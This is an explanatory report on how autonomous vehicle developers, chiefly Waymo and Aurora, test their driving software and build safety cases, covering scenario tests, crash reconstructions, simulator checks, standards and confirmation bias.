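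Engineers can't test every combination, so they have to decide which details matter. In Kusano and colleagues' driveway example, the car pulls out into the nearest lane, so it makes little difference whether the road has two lanes in that direction or five. The tests vary whether parked cars hide the driveway and whether there is an empty lane to swerve into, because those details matter.

Experts write some of the scenario descriptions by listing the possible combinations of road users, manoeuvres and road layouts, then removing those that cannot lead to a conflict. Other descriptions come from data. Police crash records show which kinds of crash happen, but they omit minor crashes and contain little detail about how the vehicles moved beforehand. Developers get those details from dashcams, studies that record ordinary people's driving, and their own test fleets. Engineers can also generate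 scenarios by computer, although one of Song and colleagues' interviewees warned that these can be unlike any real driving.

In Europe, research projects are linking national and company databases so that a developer can search them all for scenarios that fit its ODD. In *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025) explain how to estimate risk from such a database. For each scenario, the analyst multiplies how often it occurs on the road by how likely the ADS is to crash in it and by how severe the crash would be. The sum of the results is the estimated total risk within the ODD.

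An invented example shows why scenario frequencies matter. Suppose that other cars cut in sharply 100 times per million miles and that the ADS hits one in 10,000 of them, with a 10% chance of injury each time. Cut-ins then contribute 0.001 injury crashes per million miles. Suppose the developer also estimates that a pedestrian steps out from behind a truck once per million miles, and that the ADS hits one in 50 of these pedestrians, with a 50% chance of injury. That contributes 0.01, or ten times as much. If pedestrians actually step out five times per million miles, the contribution is 0.05, and the developer has underestimated the largest part of the risk. The frequencies of rare scenarios are the least certain because these scenarios are the hardest to count.

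Developers measure coverage as the share of possible situations that their scenarios represent. They may check the scenarios against known crash types or against everything that happened during road tests. Zhao and colleagues object that these measures depend on arbitrary choices, such as whether to divide speeds into steps of 5 mph or 10 mph. They also point out that a developer can reach 100% coverage by some measure and still not know how often the vehicle will crash.

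Zhao and colleagues show, with reasoning like the following, that neither chosen scenarios nor ordinary driving is always better at finding faults. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 tests equally among 100 categories of scenario, and the software has one fault, which appears only in one category. That category gets ten tests. If it makes up one in 100,000 of the situations on the road, 1,000 situations taken at random from real driving would almost certainly miss it, and the chosen scenarios do better. But if it makes up a fifth of all situations, the random sample would include it about 200 times, far more than the ten tests it gets among the chosen scenarios.

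### Waymo's collision avoidance tests

Kusano and colleagues described in 2022 how Waymo used scenario tests to prepare for rider-only service in San Francisco and central Phoenix. The tests cover only situations in which another road user does something surprising and the car must brake or swerve urgently. Waymo uses other methods to assess equipment failures.

The tests compare the car with NIEON ("non-impaired, eyes on conflict"), Waymo's model of a sober, attentive driver. No real driver is always this attentive. Waymo fitted the model's response times to recordings of human drivers who had their eyes on the road. The model responds faster when a danger develops abruptly than when it builds up gradually. Waymo then simulates braking alone, swerving left and swerving right, and uses whichever has the best outcome. This makes the model harder to beat, because a human would have to choose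 without knowing the outcome.

Waymo partly controls how hard the test is, because it chooses the model's response times and shorter times make the test stricter, but the company said it would keep tightening its targets. It used shorter times for conflicts with pedestrians and cyclists than for conflicts with vehicles, because people outside a car are more likely to be seriously injured.

For each scenario, Waymo records whether the car and the model each had a collision, and whether it counted as a serious-injury event. The collision count excludes impacts that are only to the rear of the car or happen while it is stationary. Waymo uses the impact to estimate the chance of an injury of level 3 or higher on a standard medical scale. A crash between vehicles counts as a serious-injury event if that chance is at least 5%. The threshold is 10% for cyclists, motorcyclists and adult pedestrians,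 and 1.5% for children on foot. If the car swerves into the next lane to avoid one crash and causes another there, the tests do not count the second crash.

Waymo sorts the scenarios into groups by type of conflict. In each group, the car must do at least as well as the model on both collisions and serious-injury events. It must also meet this standard across all the scenarios with vehicles and across all those with pedestrians and cyclists. Good results with cut-ins therefore cannot make up for bad results with cyclists. But the car can fail a scenario that the model passes, as long as it does better in others from the same group.

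To get a useful comparison, Waymo favours scenarios that an attentive driver could just about handle. It varies the driver model's response time and checks whether the failure rate in each group of scenarios changes by a statistically significant amount. If it doesn't, engineers add scenarios. The tests are therefore good at distinguishing a quick driver from a slow one, but less likely to reveal occasional software failures in easy situations. Waymo relies on simulated deployments and hazard analysis to find those failures.

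Waymo based its scenarios for San Francisco and central Phoenix on those it had used in the suburbs around Chandler, Arizona. Engineers removed roundabouts, which the new ODD did not include, and added light-rail crossings. They also looked for differences in recordings from test cars, which showed eight to nine times as many pedestrians as in Chandler. Crowds of more than 20 were 50 times as likely in San Francisco. On a closed course, staff acted out scenes such as a pedestrian breaking away from a group or jumping from the back of a double-parked delivery truck. Waymo used the sensor recordings to build simulations, sometimes changing people's speeds and positions to make a collision more likely.

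The final set contained over 13,000 scenarios in 35 groups, 48% of them with a pedestrian or cyclist. Waymo also ran the whole set in simulated light fog. The car met the criterion for both collisions and serious injuries. This was a substantial result for 2022, but it applied only to one release, on roads with speed limits up to 30 mph. It also can't be used to estimate crashes per million miles, because Waymo did not weight the scenarios by how often they occur.

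Kusano and colleagues then checked whether the scenarios matched what happened on the road. They reviewed 419 events in which a safety driver had taken over and a simulation predicted that the car would otherwise have collided with someone who had behaved unexpectedly. The existing scenarios did not cover 106 of these events (25%), 46 of which involved vehicles leaving parking spaces or driveways in unfamiliar ways. Waymo improved the set by adding scenarios for the missing events, but measuring the remaining gaps would require a new batch of road events.

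One test result shows how hard it can be to compare releases. In a group of scenarios with pedestrians crossing, a new release had more simulated collisions than the previous one. The old software had braked lightly and passed close to the pedestrian, while the new software braked earlier and harder. Compared with NIEON, the new release had only one more collision, because the car's earlier braking also changed when the model began to react. Waymo considered the new behaviour more cautious and took no further action. That may well have been right, but the decision required judgement beyond the scores.

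### Reconstructing fatal crashes in Chandler

A developer can also test its software in simulations of real fatal crashes. In *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (2021), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues simulated the fatal crashes from a ten-year period in the area around Chandler where Waymo was operating, replacing one of the human drivers with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver whose unexpected manoeuvre had started the conflict, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the driver who had to respond.

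Unsurprisingly, the software avoided every crash in the first role, since a car that stops at red lights and stays in its lane will not start a crash by running a light or leaving its lane. The 82% is more informative, but the other road users in these simulations behaved as they had in the original crash, and some of the original drivers had been drunk, so almost any sober driver might have done better.

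The NIEON model provides a fairer comparison. In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System* (2022), Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues ran it in the 16 cases where the software had needed to take urgent action, excluding those where another vehicle hit the car from behind.

| | Waymo's software | NIEON model |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions avoided, out of 16 | 12 | 10 |
| Reduction in serious-injury risk | 93% | 84% |

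The software avoided more collisions than the model, but the difference comes from only two cases, too few to support a strong conclusion. The software also had a lower injury risk in every case. The model starts from the car's own speed and position at the moment of conflict, so the comparison gives the software no credit for slowing down early and would not penalise it for arriving too fast.

A more serious limitation is that the sample contains only crashes that humans failed to avoid. Human drivers got through many other conflicts in Chandler safely during those ten years, and the software might have crashed in some of them. The reconstructions therefore show that Waymo's software could prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause, but not how many new deaths it would cause.

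### What would have happened without the safety driver

Supervised driving can reveal some of the crashes that the software would cause, if the developer runs a counterfactual simulation of each disengagement, or takeover by the safety driver. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) includes the results of such simulations. In 2019, Waymo's cars drove 6.1 million miles in automated mode and had 18 actual contacts with other road users or objects, all with a low risk of injury. The simulations predicted another 29, also low-risk, if the safety drivers had not taken over. Counting only the actual contacts would have missed more than 60% of the combined total.

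A developer can use such simulations to predict an injury rate. In a hypothetical example, its cars drive 2 million supervised miles, and safety drivers take over 400 times. The developer simulates all 400 events without the takeover and finds that 10 would have ended in a collision. It estimates from the speeds and angles of impact that each collision would have had a 10% chance of injuring someone. That makes one expected injury crash in 2 million miles, or 0.5 per million.

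The prediction depends on the simulator finding all the collisions. If it found only half, perhaps because its simulated pedestrians dodge cars more nimbly than real ones, there would have been 20 collisions and the predicted rate would double. The missed collisions may also be worse than the others, since a simulator that makes pedestrians too nimble will miss the crashes that hurt people most.

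| What the simulator got wrong | Collisions | Injury crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10 | 0.5 |
| Missed half the collisions, each with a 10% chance of injury | 20 | 1.0 |
| Missed half the collisions, each with a 30% chance of injury | 20 | 2.0 |

Chance adds further uncertainty, because even with a perfect simulator, a count of 10 collisions is consistent with a long-run average of about 5 to 18 over the same distance, or 0.24 to 0.92 injury crashes per million miles. All these figures are below Waymo's human benchmark of 3.77, but they cover only the crashes that safety drivers prevented, so the developer still has to add the crashes that happened. It must also allow for mistakes that the safety driver did not notice and that happened to do no harm, because only a takeover prompts a simulation.

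### Why disengagement rates mislead

The company in the example had one disengagement every 5,000 miles. That rate is easy to calculate and compare, but 390 of the 400 takeovers prevented no collision. Suppose a competitor drives the same distance with 100 disengagements, 10 of which would have ended in similar collisions without a takeover. The two companies would have the same predicted injury rate, even though the competitor disengaged a quarter as often.

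The disengagement rate also depends on the instructions to safety drivers. A company that tells them to take over at the first sign of trouble will have more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, even with identical software. Its record will look worse although it is testing more safely. A company could improve its rate without making its software safer by moving its tests to quieter streets or asking drivers to intervene later.

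Researchers have used disengagements to track progress, including those in company reports to California's Department of Motor Vehicles. Some fitted statistical models that assume software becomes more reliable as engineers fix its faults. Zhao and colleagues warn that nobody can trust such models in advance, and that even one that usually works well can occasionally be seriously wrong. A falling disengagement rate may indicate progress if the routes, instructions and reporting rules stay the same, but even then it does not show whether the remaining disengagements are the dangerous ones.

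### An outside assessment from the University of Michigan

Waymo evaluated its own system in all the tests described so far. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part I*, propose tests that an outside organisation could run without knowing how the software works. One part resembles a driving test, with set tasks such as turning left across traffic. The other puts the vehicle into simulated traffic and estimates how often it crashes.

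For the set tasks, Liu and colleagues grade each case by how hard the vehicle would have to brake to avoid a collision. They compare this with recordings of human drivers, such as 11,701 cases in which one vehicle cut in front of another. They leave out cases that need almost no response or are impossible to handle, and concentrate testing on the hardest of the rest. Each case runs three times, and the vehicle fails the whole task if it collides once.

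The simulated traffic uses importance sampling, which makes dangerous events more common and then corrects the results for the increase. Suppose a driver runs a red light in front of the vehicle in one of every 10,000 real trips. The tester makes it happen in one trip out of ten, which is 1,000 times the real rate. In 1,000 simulated trips, it happens 100 times and the vehicle crashes in five of them. The tester counts each of those crashes as a thousandth of a crash, which gives 0.005 crashes in 1,000 trips, or five per million. Ordinary simulated driving would need about 200,000 trips to produce one such crash.

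*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to Autoware, an open-source driving system. Autoware passed 6 of 14 tasks. It responded correctly to traffic lights and to pedestrians at crossings, but collided in 79% of runs in which a pedestrian crossed away from a crossing and in 71% of runs in which an oncoming vehicle strayed into its lane. It also failed the unprotected left turn, though it collided in fewer than 3% of those runs.

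In about 3,500 laps of simulated traffic, Autoware had an estimated 3.01 crashes per thousand miles. Human drivers in Michigan have about 3 per million miles, so Autoware's rate was roughly 1,000 times theirs. The simulation counts even the slightest contact, while crash records omit many minor collisions. This may explain some of the difference, but it could hardly explain a factor of 1,000.

The laps also exposed specific faults. Autoware sometimes got stuck in a roundabout after another vehicle edged in at a particular angle, which its developers fixed after Liu and colleagues reported it. Autoware also stopped in the middle of a junction to give way to a car facing a red light, because its predictions did not account for traffic lights.

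We cannot judge from these results how safe commercial robotaxis are. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Autoware may not perform as well as a system like Waymo's. They also bypassed Autoware's cameras and other sensors and gave the software the exact location of every object, so the crash rate reflects only how it decides and moves. On a closed course, a Tesla Model 3 running version 12.5.5 of Full Self-Driving passed ten cases with a dummy car and a dummy child. This shows that outsiders can run such tests on a commercial car, but ten cases covering two tasks provide very little evidence about the car's safety.

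The assessment still complements Waymo's tests, because it includes the easy situations that Waymo deliberately did not oversample. Liu and colleagues cite a study in which more than 90% of autonomous vehicle crashes happened without unusual road conditions or dangerous behaviour beforehand. If that is typical, a developer that concentrates on extreme cases may overlook the situations in which most of its crashes will occur.

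### How to check a simulator

All of this evidence depends on the simulator's accuracy. Before each new driverless operation, Waymo repeats about 70 of its simulated scenarios on a closed course with the same software. The simulator passes if it predicts at least as many collisions as happen on the course and the simulated car is level with or ahead of the real one in most runs. A simulated car that is further ahead has braked later or less, so any error should make the software look worse than it is.

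This is a sensible check because a false alarm wastes engineers' time, while a missed collision can kill someone. But the 70 scenarios are only about 0.5% of the 13,000. For safety, they use soft dummies of pedestrians and cyclists, and they do not directly check a crash at speed with another car. Waymo also ran the whole evaluation about ten times with the same software, and in 95% of comparisons the collision score for a group changed by no more than 1.5%. This shows that the simulator is consistent, though its results can still be wrong.

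The simulated human drivers in Liu and colleagues' simulation had 2.93 crashes per million miles, compared with 3.00 in Michigan crash records, and a similar mix of crash types. This match is only limited evidence that the simulation is realistic, because they had adjusted how often the simulated drivers make mistakes until the crashes matched real statistics. They had no real data on traffic density, speeds or waiting times at lights to compare with the simulation.

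Zhao and colleagues suggest a statistical check of whether a simulator's near-miss rate matches the rate on the road, and illustrate it with invented numbers. A vehicle has 17 near misses in 500 scenarios on the road, a rate of 3.4%, and 45 in 2,000 comparable simulated scenarios, a rate of 2.25%. The developer wants to be 95% confident that the two rates differ by no more than two percentage points, but the data give only 83% confidence. Running 4,000 simulated scenarios raises the confidence to 91%. The simulator passes only after engineers improve it and its near-miss rate rises to 2.9%.

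The developer then runs 50,000 scenarios on the improved simulator and gets a near-miss rate of 2.83%, with a 95% confidence interval from 2.69% to 2.98%. The road result of 3.4% lies outside this narrow interval, which accounts only for the uncertainty from running a limited number of simulations. It does not include any difference between the simulator and the road. More simulation cannot measure that difference, and 500 road scenarios are too few to measure it well.

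Song and colleagues' interviewees also said that a simulator that works well for testing path planning may be useless for testing object detection in low sun. The software can also behave differently on the vehicle's own computers than on the machines used to develop it. Waymo allows for this by slowing each part of its simulated software to run nearly as slowly as it ever does in a real car.

### What remains unknown about rare events

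Comparing a simulator with road data is a much weaker test of how it models crashes than of how it models near misses. If a vehicle crashes in one of every million scenarios, a sample of 500 will almost certainly contain no crashes, so a simulator that could never produce a crash would match the sample perfectly. Zhao and colleagues conclude that developers also need evidence about how well the simulator's physics and engineering were done, and say nobody has yet worked out how to combine that evidence formally with the test results.

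Importance sampling does not remove the difficulty either, because it can make a rare event more common only if the simulated traffic can produce it. For example, a simulation that doesn't include mattresses will never produce one falling from a van. Liu and colleagues' method also identifies dangerous moments by estimating whether a human-like driver would crash, so it may underweight situations that are easy for people but hard for software.

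Zhao and colleagues cite an old study of large IBM software systems, in which more than 60% of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. A tester would have almost no chance of finding any particular one, and fixing it would barely improve the average safety of a single vehicle. But a fleet of 5,000 vehicles in constant use would encounter each of these faults about once a year, and if there were hundreds of them, the fleet would have several failures a week.

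### How companies decide that they have tested enough

Song and colleagues interviewed one practitioner at each of nine companies for about an hour, asking how they decide when testing is sufficient. The companies were in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium, and most were large vehicle manufacturers.

The practitioners used requirements set before the tests, coverage measures, certification results and comparisons with human drivers, and none described a single threshold. Two also looked at whether the vehicle kept behaving as expected as its mileage grew, and one of them described releases in stages, each with a mileage target. When the numbers were inconclusive, two said they relied partly on engineering experience. Two said time and resources also limited how much they tested.

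The interviewees suggested ways to collect more scenarios and make simulations more realistic, but they had no general solution for failures that occur once and never again under the same conditions, or for deciding how safe is safe enough. The study interviewed nine people, seven of them recruited through the researchers' existing contacts and none based in the United States, so it cannot show how Waymo or Aurora makes such decisions. It does suggest that using test results to justify a decision is harder than producing them. One interviewee proposed setting out the evidence as a structured safety argument, but still found it hard to say what would justify the top-level claim that the vehicle is safe enough.

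## Writing the safety case

In a safety case, the developer has to show how its test results together justify removing the safety driver, so that other people can check each step of the reasoning. Those results might include software that passed thousands of simulated scenarios and backup brakes that worked on a closed course.

Safety cases are older than automated driving. Aurora points to their use in nuclear power, aviation, rail and medical devices. Favarò and colleagues note that industries often wrote safety cases only after a disaster, and cite the inquiries into the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988 and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

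### Claims, arguments, evidence and defeaters

A safety case starts with a top claim, such as "our trucks are acceptably safe to drive this route without a human". Nobody can test a claim that broad, so the authors break it into narrower sub-claims, and break those down again until a test, an analysis or a document can support each of the lowest ones. The argument is the reasoning for why each claim would be true if all its sub-claims were true.

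Whether evidence supports a claim depends on how the claim is worded. Aurora, for example, simulated fatal crashes that involved heavy trucks on its Dallas–Houston route between 2018 and 2022. In 29 of these, its ADS could have been driving the vehicle that started the crash, and Aurora concluded that the ADS would have prevented all 29. Like Waymo's reconstructions in Chandler, these simulations are good evidence that the trucks would not start the kinds of crash that people had started, but much weaker evidence that they would cause fewer deaths overall.

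The safety case also states its context, meaning the vehicle, route and conditions the claim applies to. It lists the assumptions it relies on but does not prove, for example, that staff inspect every truck before it leaves.

A defeater is a reason why a claim might be false or why the evidence might not support it. "The backup computer overheats in August" is a defeater for the claim that the backup works. "All the tests took place in January" is a defeater for the evidence, even if the backup works.

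Many engineers draw the case as a diagram in Goal Structuring Notation, in which claims (called goals) branch down to the evidence, and context and assumptions have their own symbols. Others write it as claims, arguments and evidence in text or tables. Making the weak points easy for a reader to find matters more than the choice of format.

### A worked example: losing the main computer

Suppose a developer has to argue that a truck reaches a minimal risk condition if its main computer fails. The example and its numbers are invented, but the claim would fit under Aurora's published claim that its vehicles are acceptably safe when faults occur. The context is one freeway route in dry weather, at 65 mph with a loaded trailer. The developer estimates that the main computer fails once every 5 million miles.

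| Sub-claim | Evidence | Defeater |
|---|---|---|
| The backup computer takes over within 0.1 seconds | 300 fault-injection tests on the real computers | A frozen computer may keep sending old commands |
| The backup can steer the truck out of traffic and stop it | Closed-course tests at 65 mph | Some stretches have no shoulder |
| The two computers do not fail together | Separate power and cooling, and an analysis of shared causes | Both may receive the same faulty software update |

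If all three sub-claims are true, the truck should reach the shoulder. A good reviewer would still ask whether a sub-claim is missing. For instance, if the main computer controls the warning lights, the truck could stop on the shoulder in the dark with its lights off, so the case needs a fourth sub-claim about the lights.

To test the first sub-claim, engineers cut the power to the main computer 300 times, at random moments in simulated drives. Each time, the backup takes over within 0.1 seconds, during which the truck travels about 3 metres. The formula for miles without a crash also works for tests without a failure, so the developer can claim with 95% confidence that the takeover fails at most 3.00/300, or 1%, of the time. Since the main computer fails once in 5 million miles, a failed takeover should happen no more than once in 500 million miles.

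But all 300 of those tests cut the power, and a computer can also freeze while it continues to send its last command. The backup still receives messages and may treat the main computer as healthy, while the truck keeps steering straight as it enters a bend. The tests would have had the same results whether or not the backup could detect this failure, so they provide no evidence against the defeater.

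The engineers therefore freeze the main computer in another 300 tests. Suppose that in 12 of them the backup takes 1.5 seconds to react, during which the truck travels about 44 metres. The sub-claim is false, and the developer has to change the truck. The engineers add a counter to each message so that the backup can distinguish a new command from a repeated one. They then rerun all 600 tests, and no takeover is late. The developer should keep the failed tests in the safety case, because an engineer who joins later might otherwise remove the counter without knowing why it was there.

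More testing cannot resolve the defeater about the shoulder. If 5% of the route consists of bridges and roadworks with no shoulder, the main computer will fail on one of those stretches about once in 100 million miles, five times as often as the failed takeovers that took 600 tests to investigate. The developer could design the backup to continue to the next shoulder, keep driverless trucks off those stretches, or accept that the truck will sometimes stop in its lane. Stopping in the lane is sometimes reasonable. In *Building Trust in AV Safety*, an episode of the SAE Tomorrow Today podcast, two AVSC staff discuss when it is safer for a vehicle to stay stopped there. If the developer chooses this option, it has to change the claim, because the truck will no longer get out of traffic everywhere on the route.

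The developer also needs a safety performance indicator, a measurement that shows during operation whether a claim still holds. Each truck could test the takeover before every trip. If trips average 240 miles, a fleet that drives 100,000 miles a week would produce more than 400 measurements a week. A single takeover slower than 0.1 seconds would show that the claim is false for that truck. Counting failed takeovers on the road would be far too slow, because the fleet would lose a main computer only about once a year. The test cannot reproduce the heat and vibration of a long drive, so the developer would also count the faults that each computer reports on the road.

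Aurora's published example of an indicator, hard braking, is less direct. A truck that brakes hard may have avoided a crash, so one instance proves little, but Aurora would investigate if the rate rose.

### What the standards require

UL 4600 is a voluntary American standard for autonomous products, first published in 2020, with a third edition in 2023. It lists topics that a safety case must address, including machine learning, maintenance, people's interaction with the vehicle and safety performance indicators. According to Favarò and colleagues, these topics are a minimum, and the developer chooses how to write and structure the case.

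UL 4600 sets no pass mark for the vehicle, such as a maximum crash rate or a minimum number of test miles. Two developers could both address the loss of a main computer, with one accepting a failed stop every 10 million miles and the other every billion. Each would have to argue that its figure was acceptable, and an assessor would have to judge the argument. A reader who is told that a company follows UL 4600 therefore learns which subjects the company has considered, but very little about how safe its vehicles are.

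The other main document is ISO/TS 5083:2025, which gives guidance on designing, verifying and validating automated driving systems at Levels 3 and 4. It is a technical specification, which has a lower status than an ISO standard. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) presents it as complementary to UL 4600. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions and ISO 21448 covers functional shortcomings, but the paper describes them as insufficient for Levels 3 to 5.

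Developers can start a safety case from a template. The University of York's *SACE* guidance offers argument patterns that engineers adapt to their own system, and *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) offers a framework specifically for autonomous vehicles. Using a template can help a company notice a hazard it had overlooked, but engineers may fill it in without thinking about what is unusual about their own vehicle.

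### How Aurora closed its case

The top claim in Aurora's safety case is that its self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads. Aurora divides this claim into five subclaims, which its *Safety Case Framework Development and Tailoring* (2021) explains.

| Heading | Claim | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Proficient | The vehicle is acceptably safe in normal operation | Design, engineering, testing and driving behaviour |
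| Fail-safe | It is acceptably safe when there are faults and failures | Detecting faults and responding to them |
| Continuously improving | The company evaluates and resolves identified safety issues that pose an unreasonable risk | Field data, indicators and the search for new risks |
| Resilient | It is acceptably safe under foreseeable misuse and unavoidable events | Attacks, abuse and adverse events |
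| Trustworthy | The company is trustworthy | Safety culture, openness and outside review |

The third claim covers only the issues that Aurora has identified, so it depends heavily on how well the company looks for them. The fifth is about the company, which makes sense because a well-designed truck can become dangerous if staff are afraid to report problems. But some of the evidence for this claim, such as good relations with officials, has little to do with how the truck drives.

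The framework is a general list of claims, from which Aurora selects those that apply to a particular vehicle and use. According to Aurora (2022), a safety case had about 200 claims for trucks with an operator, almost 500 for trucks without one, and about 550 for driverless trucks that customers own and run. Some claims no longer apply once the operator is removed, such as the claim that only qualified operators can get the keys.

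Aurora assigns each claim to a team, which collects the evidence for it. Product evidence includes test results and specifications. Process evidence, such as an internal audit, shows that staff produced those results carefully and with independent review. Aurora requires both, because a test report is of little use if nobody knows which software the engineers tested.

Aurora then "closes" each claim. If the truck meets the requirement in testing, staff attach the evidence. If it doesn't, Aurora identifies the resulting risk, then resolves it, reduces it or accepts it. The Safety Review Board, a group of senior leaders, decides whether to accept a risk. It can also attach conditions to an operation or postpone it. A closed case may therefore contain requirements that the truck did not meet, along with the board's decision that the remaining risk was tolerable. This is reasonable, since no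 vehicle meets every requirement perfectly, but it makes the list of accepted risks one of the most important parts of the safety case.

When Aurora published its safety report in March 2025, it was still "on the verge of closing" its Dallas–Houston safety case. Aurora's *First Quarter 2025 Shareholder Letter* (2025) reports that the company closed the remaining software and vehicle claims in April. This brought its Autonomy Readiness Measure, a weighted score of how complete the claims were, to 100%. Regular driverless runs began on 27 April.

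The measure shows how much of the planned work Aurora had finished, so 100% is not a safety score. It could not account for claims that nobody had thought to write. The approval also covered fewer conditions than the March report, which included night driving and light to medium rain in Aurora's plans for launch and the rest of 2025. In May the company had validated driverless trucks only by day, in clear weather and with two types of trailer. Within weeks of the launch, it put an observer back in the cab at the truck maker's request.

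Aurora's policy is to maintain a closed safety case for each release. Beuse (2025), writing as the company's safety chief in *Guiding the Industry*, said it had since closed cases for several releases. Phoenix Chamber's *Aurora Triples Driverless Network to 10 Routes* (2026) reports that Aurora validated night driving in the second release and the route to El Paso in the third, and ran over four million tests before clearing the next release. Outsiders can learn little from the number of tests without knowing the scenarios and results.

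Aurora has published the top four levels of its framework, in a version dated January 2023. Outsiders can see which subjects it considers, which is more than most developers disclose, but not the completed case, the evidence, the weights in the readiness measure or the risks that the board accepted. In the worked example above, they could learn that Aurora has redundant computers but not how often the takeover failed in testing.

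### How Waymo questions its own case

Favarò and colleagues describe a safety case that starts from the tests and analyses Waymo already used. Each of these methods has an acceptance criterion, and a release decision draws on all of them. For each method, they claim that the criterion is an explicit way to judge some part of rider-only driving. They support this with two sub-claims, that the criterion is reasonable and that the method produces credible evidence that the release meets it.

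If Waymo's car beats the NIEON model in the collision avoidance tests, a reviewer has to check both whether the simulator's result is accurate and whether the model is a good standard. These questions are easy to confuse, but a yes to one doesn't guarantee a yes to the other.

Waymo calls the wider check a case credibility assessment. Reviewers work from the top down, asking whether each criterion is reasonable and whether the criteria together are enough to show an absence of unreasonable risk. They also work from the bottom up, asking how rigorous each method is and whether it covers the right situations. Finally, they check that staff follow the processes described in the case.

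Favarò and colleagues use a chart to show how this works for the collision avoidance tests. It greys out the areas that the tests do not cover, such as conflicts that the car itself starts, and marks the most severe crashes as an area where the tests provide weaker evidence. Reviewers can then see which hazards need another method. Waymo needs a check like this because it builds the case from existing methods, and a hazard that none of them covers would otherwise be left out. Aurora has the opposite problem because it starts from the top, and so can write a sensible claim that does not match what its engineers do.

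Waymo writes its arguments in tables, in ordinary language. Besides the argument and evidence, the tables have a column for limitations and another for counter-arguments, where Waymo explains why it rejected an alternative. The counter-arguments column is useful, but an alternative is not always a defeater. Waymo might explain at length why it preferred one driver model to another without asking what would happen if the simulator left out the hardest cases. That question would have to go in the limitations column.

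*Assessing a Safety Case*, a later paper by Schnelle, Favaro and colleagues at Waymo (2025), proposes scoring how well the evidence supports each claim. They distinguish procedural support, which shows that the company has specified a suitable process, from evidence that staff have carried it out. In the worked example, a written procedure for testing the takeover would provide procedural support even if nobody had run the tests. Schnelle and colleagues call their method a starting point that is "not conclusive on its own". This is fair, because high scores for individual claims cannot show that the list of claims is complete.

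Favarò and colleagues call their paper "a methods paper, not a results paper". It contains no completed case, so readers can see the columns for limitations and counter-arguments but not what Waymo wrote in them. Aurora has published more of the claims in its safety case, while Waymo has published much more about its test methods and crash record. Neither company has released enough for an outsider to follow one branch from the top claim to the test results. The next section describes the twelve criteria behind Waymo's release decisions.

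### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod disaster

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, objects that people who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. In a 2020 white paper discussed by Favarò and colleagues, she raises the concern that authors write the case after the engineering is finished and include only favourable information. She also criticises Goal Structuring Notation because a tree of separate claims can encourage this bias. In the worked example, the sub-claims about the two computers have separate rows, but hot weather could make both false.

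The standard example of a failed safety case is that of the Royal Air Force Nimrod, one of which caught fire over Afghanistan in September 2006 after refuelling in the air, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a recent safety case, but in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), an official inquiry, the barrister Charles Haddon-Cave found that a competent one would have identified the danger. The people responsible had assumed that the aircraft was safe because the type had flown for some 30 years, so the work became a paperwork exercise. The contractor left more than 40% of the hazards open, and the independent adviser signed off the work without reading the contractor's reports.

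A driverless fleet with a long clean record could produce the same complacency. Part of Leveson's objection can also be made against Waymo, because it was already carrying passengers without a driver in Arizona and California in 2023, while its formal safety case was still in development. Favarò and colleagues reply that the case records safety processes the company had used for years. This answers the charge that Waymo did the safety work afterwards, but there is still a temptation to justify a service that is already running.

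Waymo also responds by dividing the work. Safety experts who did not develop the methods write the case, the owners of the methods check it for accuracy, and another internal reviewer looks for bias. Favarò and colleagues say this separation helps the writers find defeaters. That is plausible, because an engineer who has spent years on a simulator may find it hard to imagine how its results could be misleading. But everyone involved works for Waymo and knows that the company wants to expand.

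Haddon-Cave, however, wanted safety cases to be short and "home-grown", written by the people who know the system, because the Nimrod's operators had handed theirs to contractors. Aurora follows the second part of this advice by giving each claim to the responsible team, but its case is not short, with almost 500 claims and thousands of pieces of evidence. A sensible compromise would be for the engineers to write the case and for someone else to look for flaws in it.

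Assurance 2.0, a method that the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have developed since 2020, requires the people writing a safety case to search for defeaters, which are reasons to doubt the argument. They must record each defeater in the case and explain how they resolved it. They must also justify why a set of sub-claims is enough to support the main claim, and ask how much more likely the evidence would be if a claim were true than if it were false.

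The frozen computer shows why the last question is useful. The backup was just as likely to pass the power-cut tests even if it could not detect a freeze. But a backup that missed 5% of freezes would have only about a one in 5 million chance of passing 300 tests that freeze the computer.

Assurance 2.0 is the most direct answer to confirmation bias, because it requires the people writing a safety case to look for reasons it could be wrong, called defeaters. It still relies on someone thinking of a failure such as a frozen computer. A team in a hurry to launch can also list and answer only weak defeaters, leaving out a difficult one.

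The industry responded in October 2025, when AVSC (2025) published a 21-page best practice for assessing whether evidence supports the claims in a safety case. It provides criteria and examples to help reviewers find gaps and evaluate uncertainty. Aurora helped write it, and Beuse explains that it concentrates on the lowest-level claims and works with any format. This should make it harder to hide a vague claim among many documents. It helps less when a claim is missing, such as the one about the warning lights, because reviewers then have no evidence to examine. The best practice is also voluntary, and developers had a large part in writing it.

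### How independent is outside assessment?

A company that writes its own safety case usually also decides whether the case is good enough. Aurora's Safety Review Board consists of senior leaders. So does the board of the same name at Motional, a robotaxi developer, according to Motional's *Voluntary Safety Self Assessment 2026*. These leaders know their company's system well and can stop a launch, but they are also responsible for its deadlines and budget. Aurora also has an outside Safety Advisory Board that meets monthly, but its role is to advise.

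Several developers have therefore hired outside assessors. Waymo (2025) announced in November that the German testing company TÜV SÜD had audited its safety case programme. The auditors reviewed policies, interviewed staff and checked that Waymo applied them consistently. They found that the programme followed the AVSC best practice, then about a month old, and met ISO 15026-2, an international standard for assurance cases. The audit is good evidence that Waymo has an orderly process and uses it. Waymo does not claim in the announcement that TÜV SÜD repeated the safety analysis or agreed that the remaining risk was acceptable.

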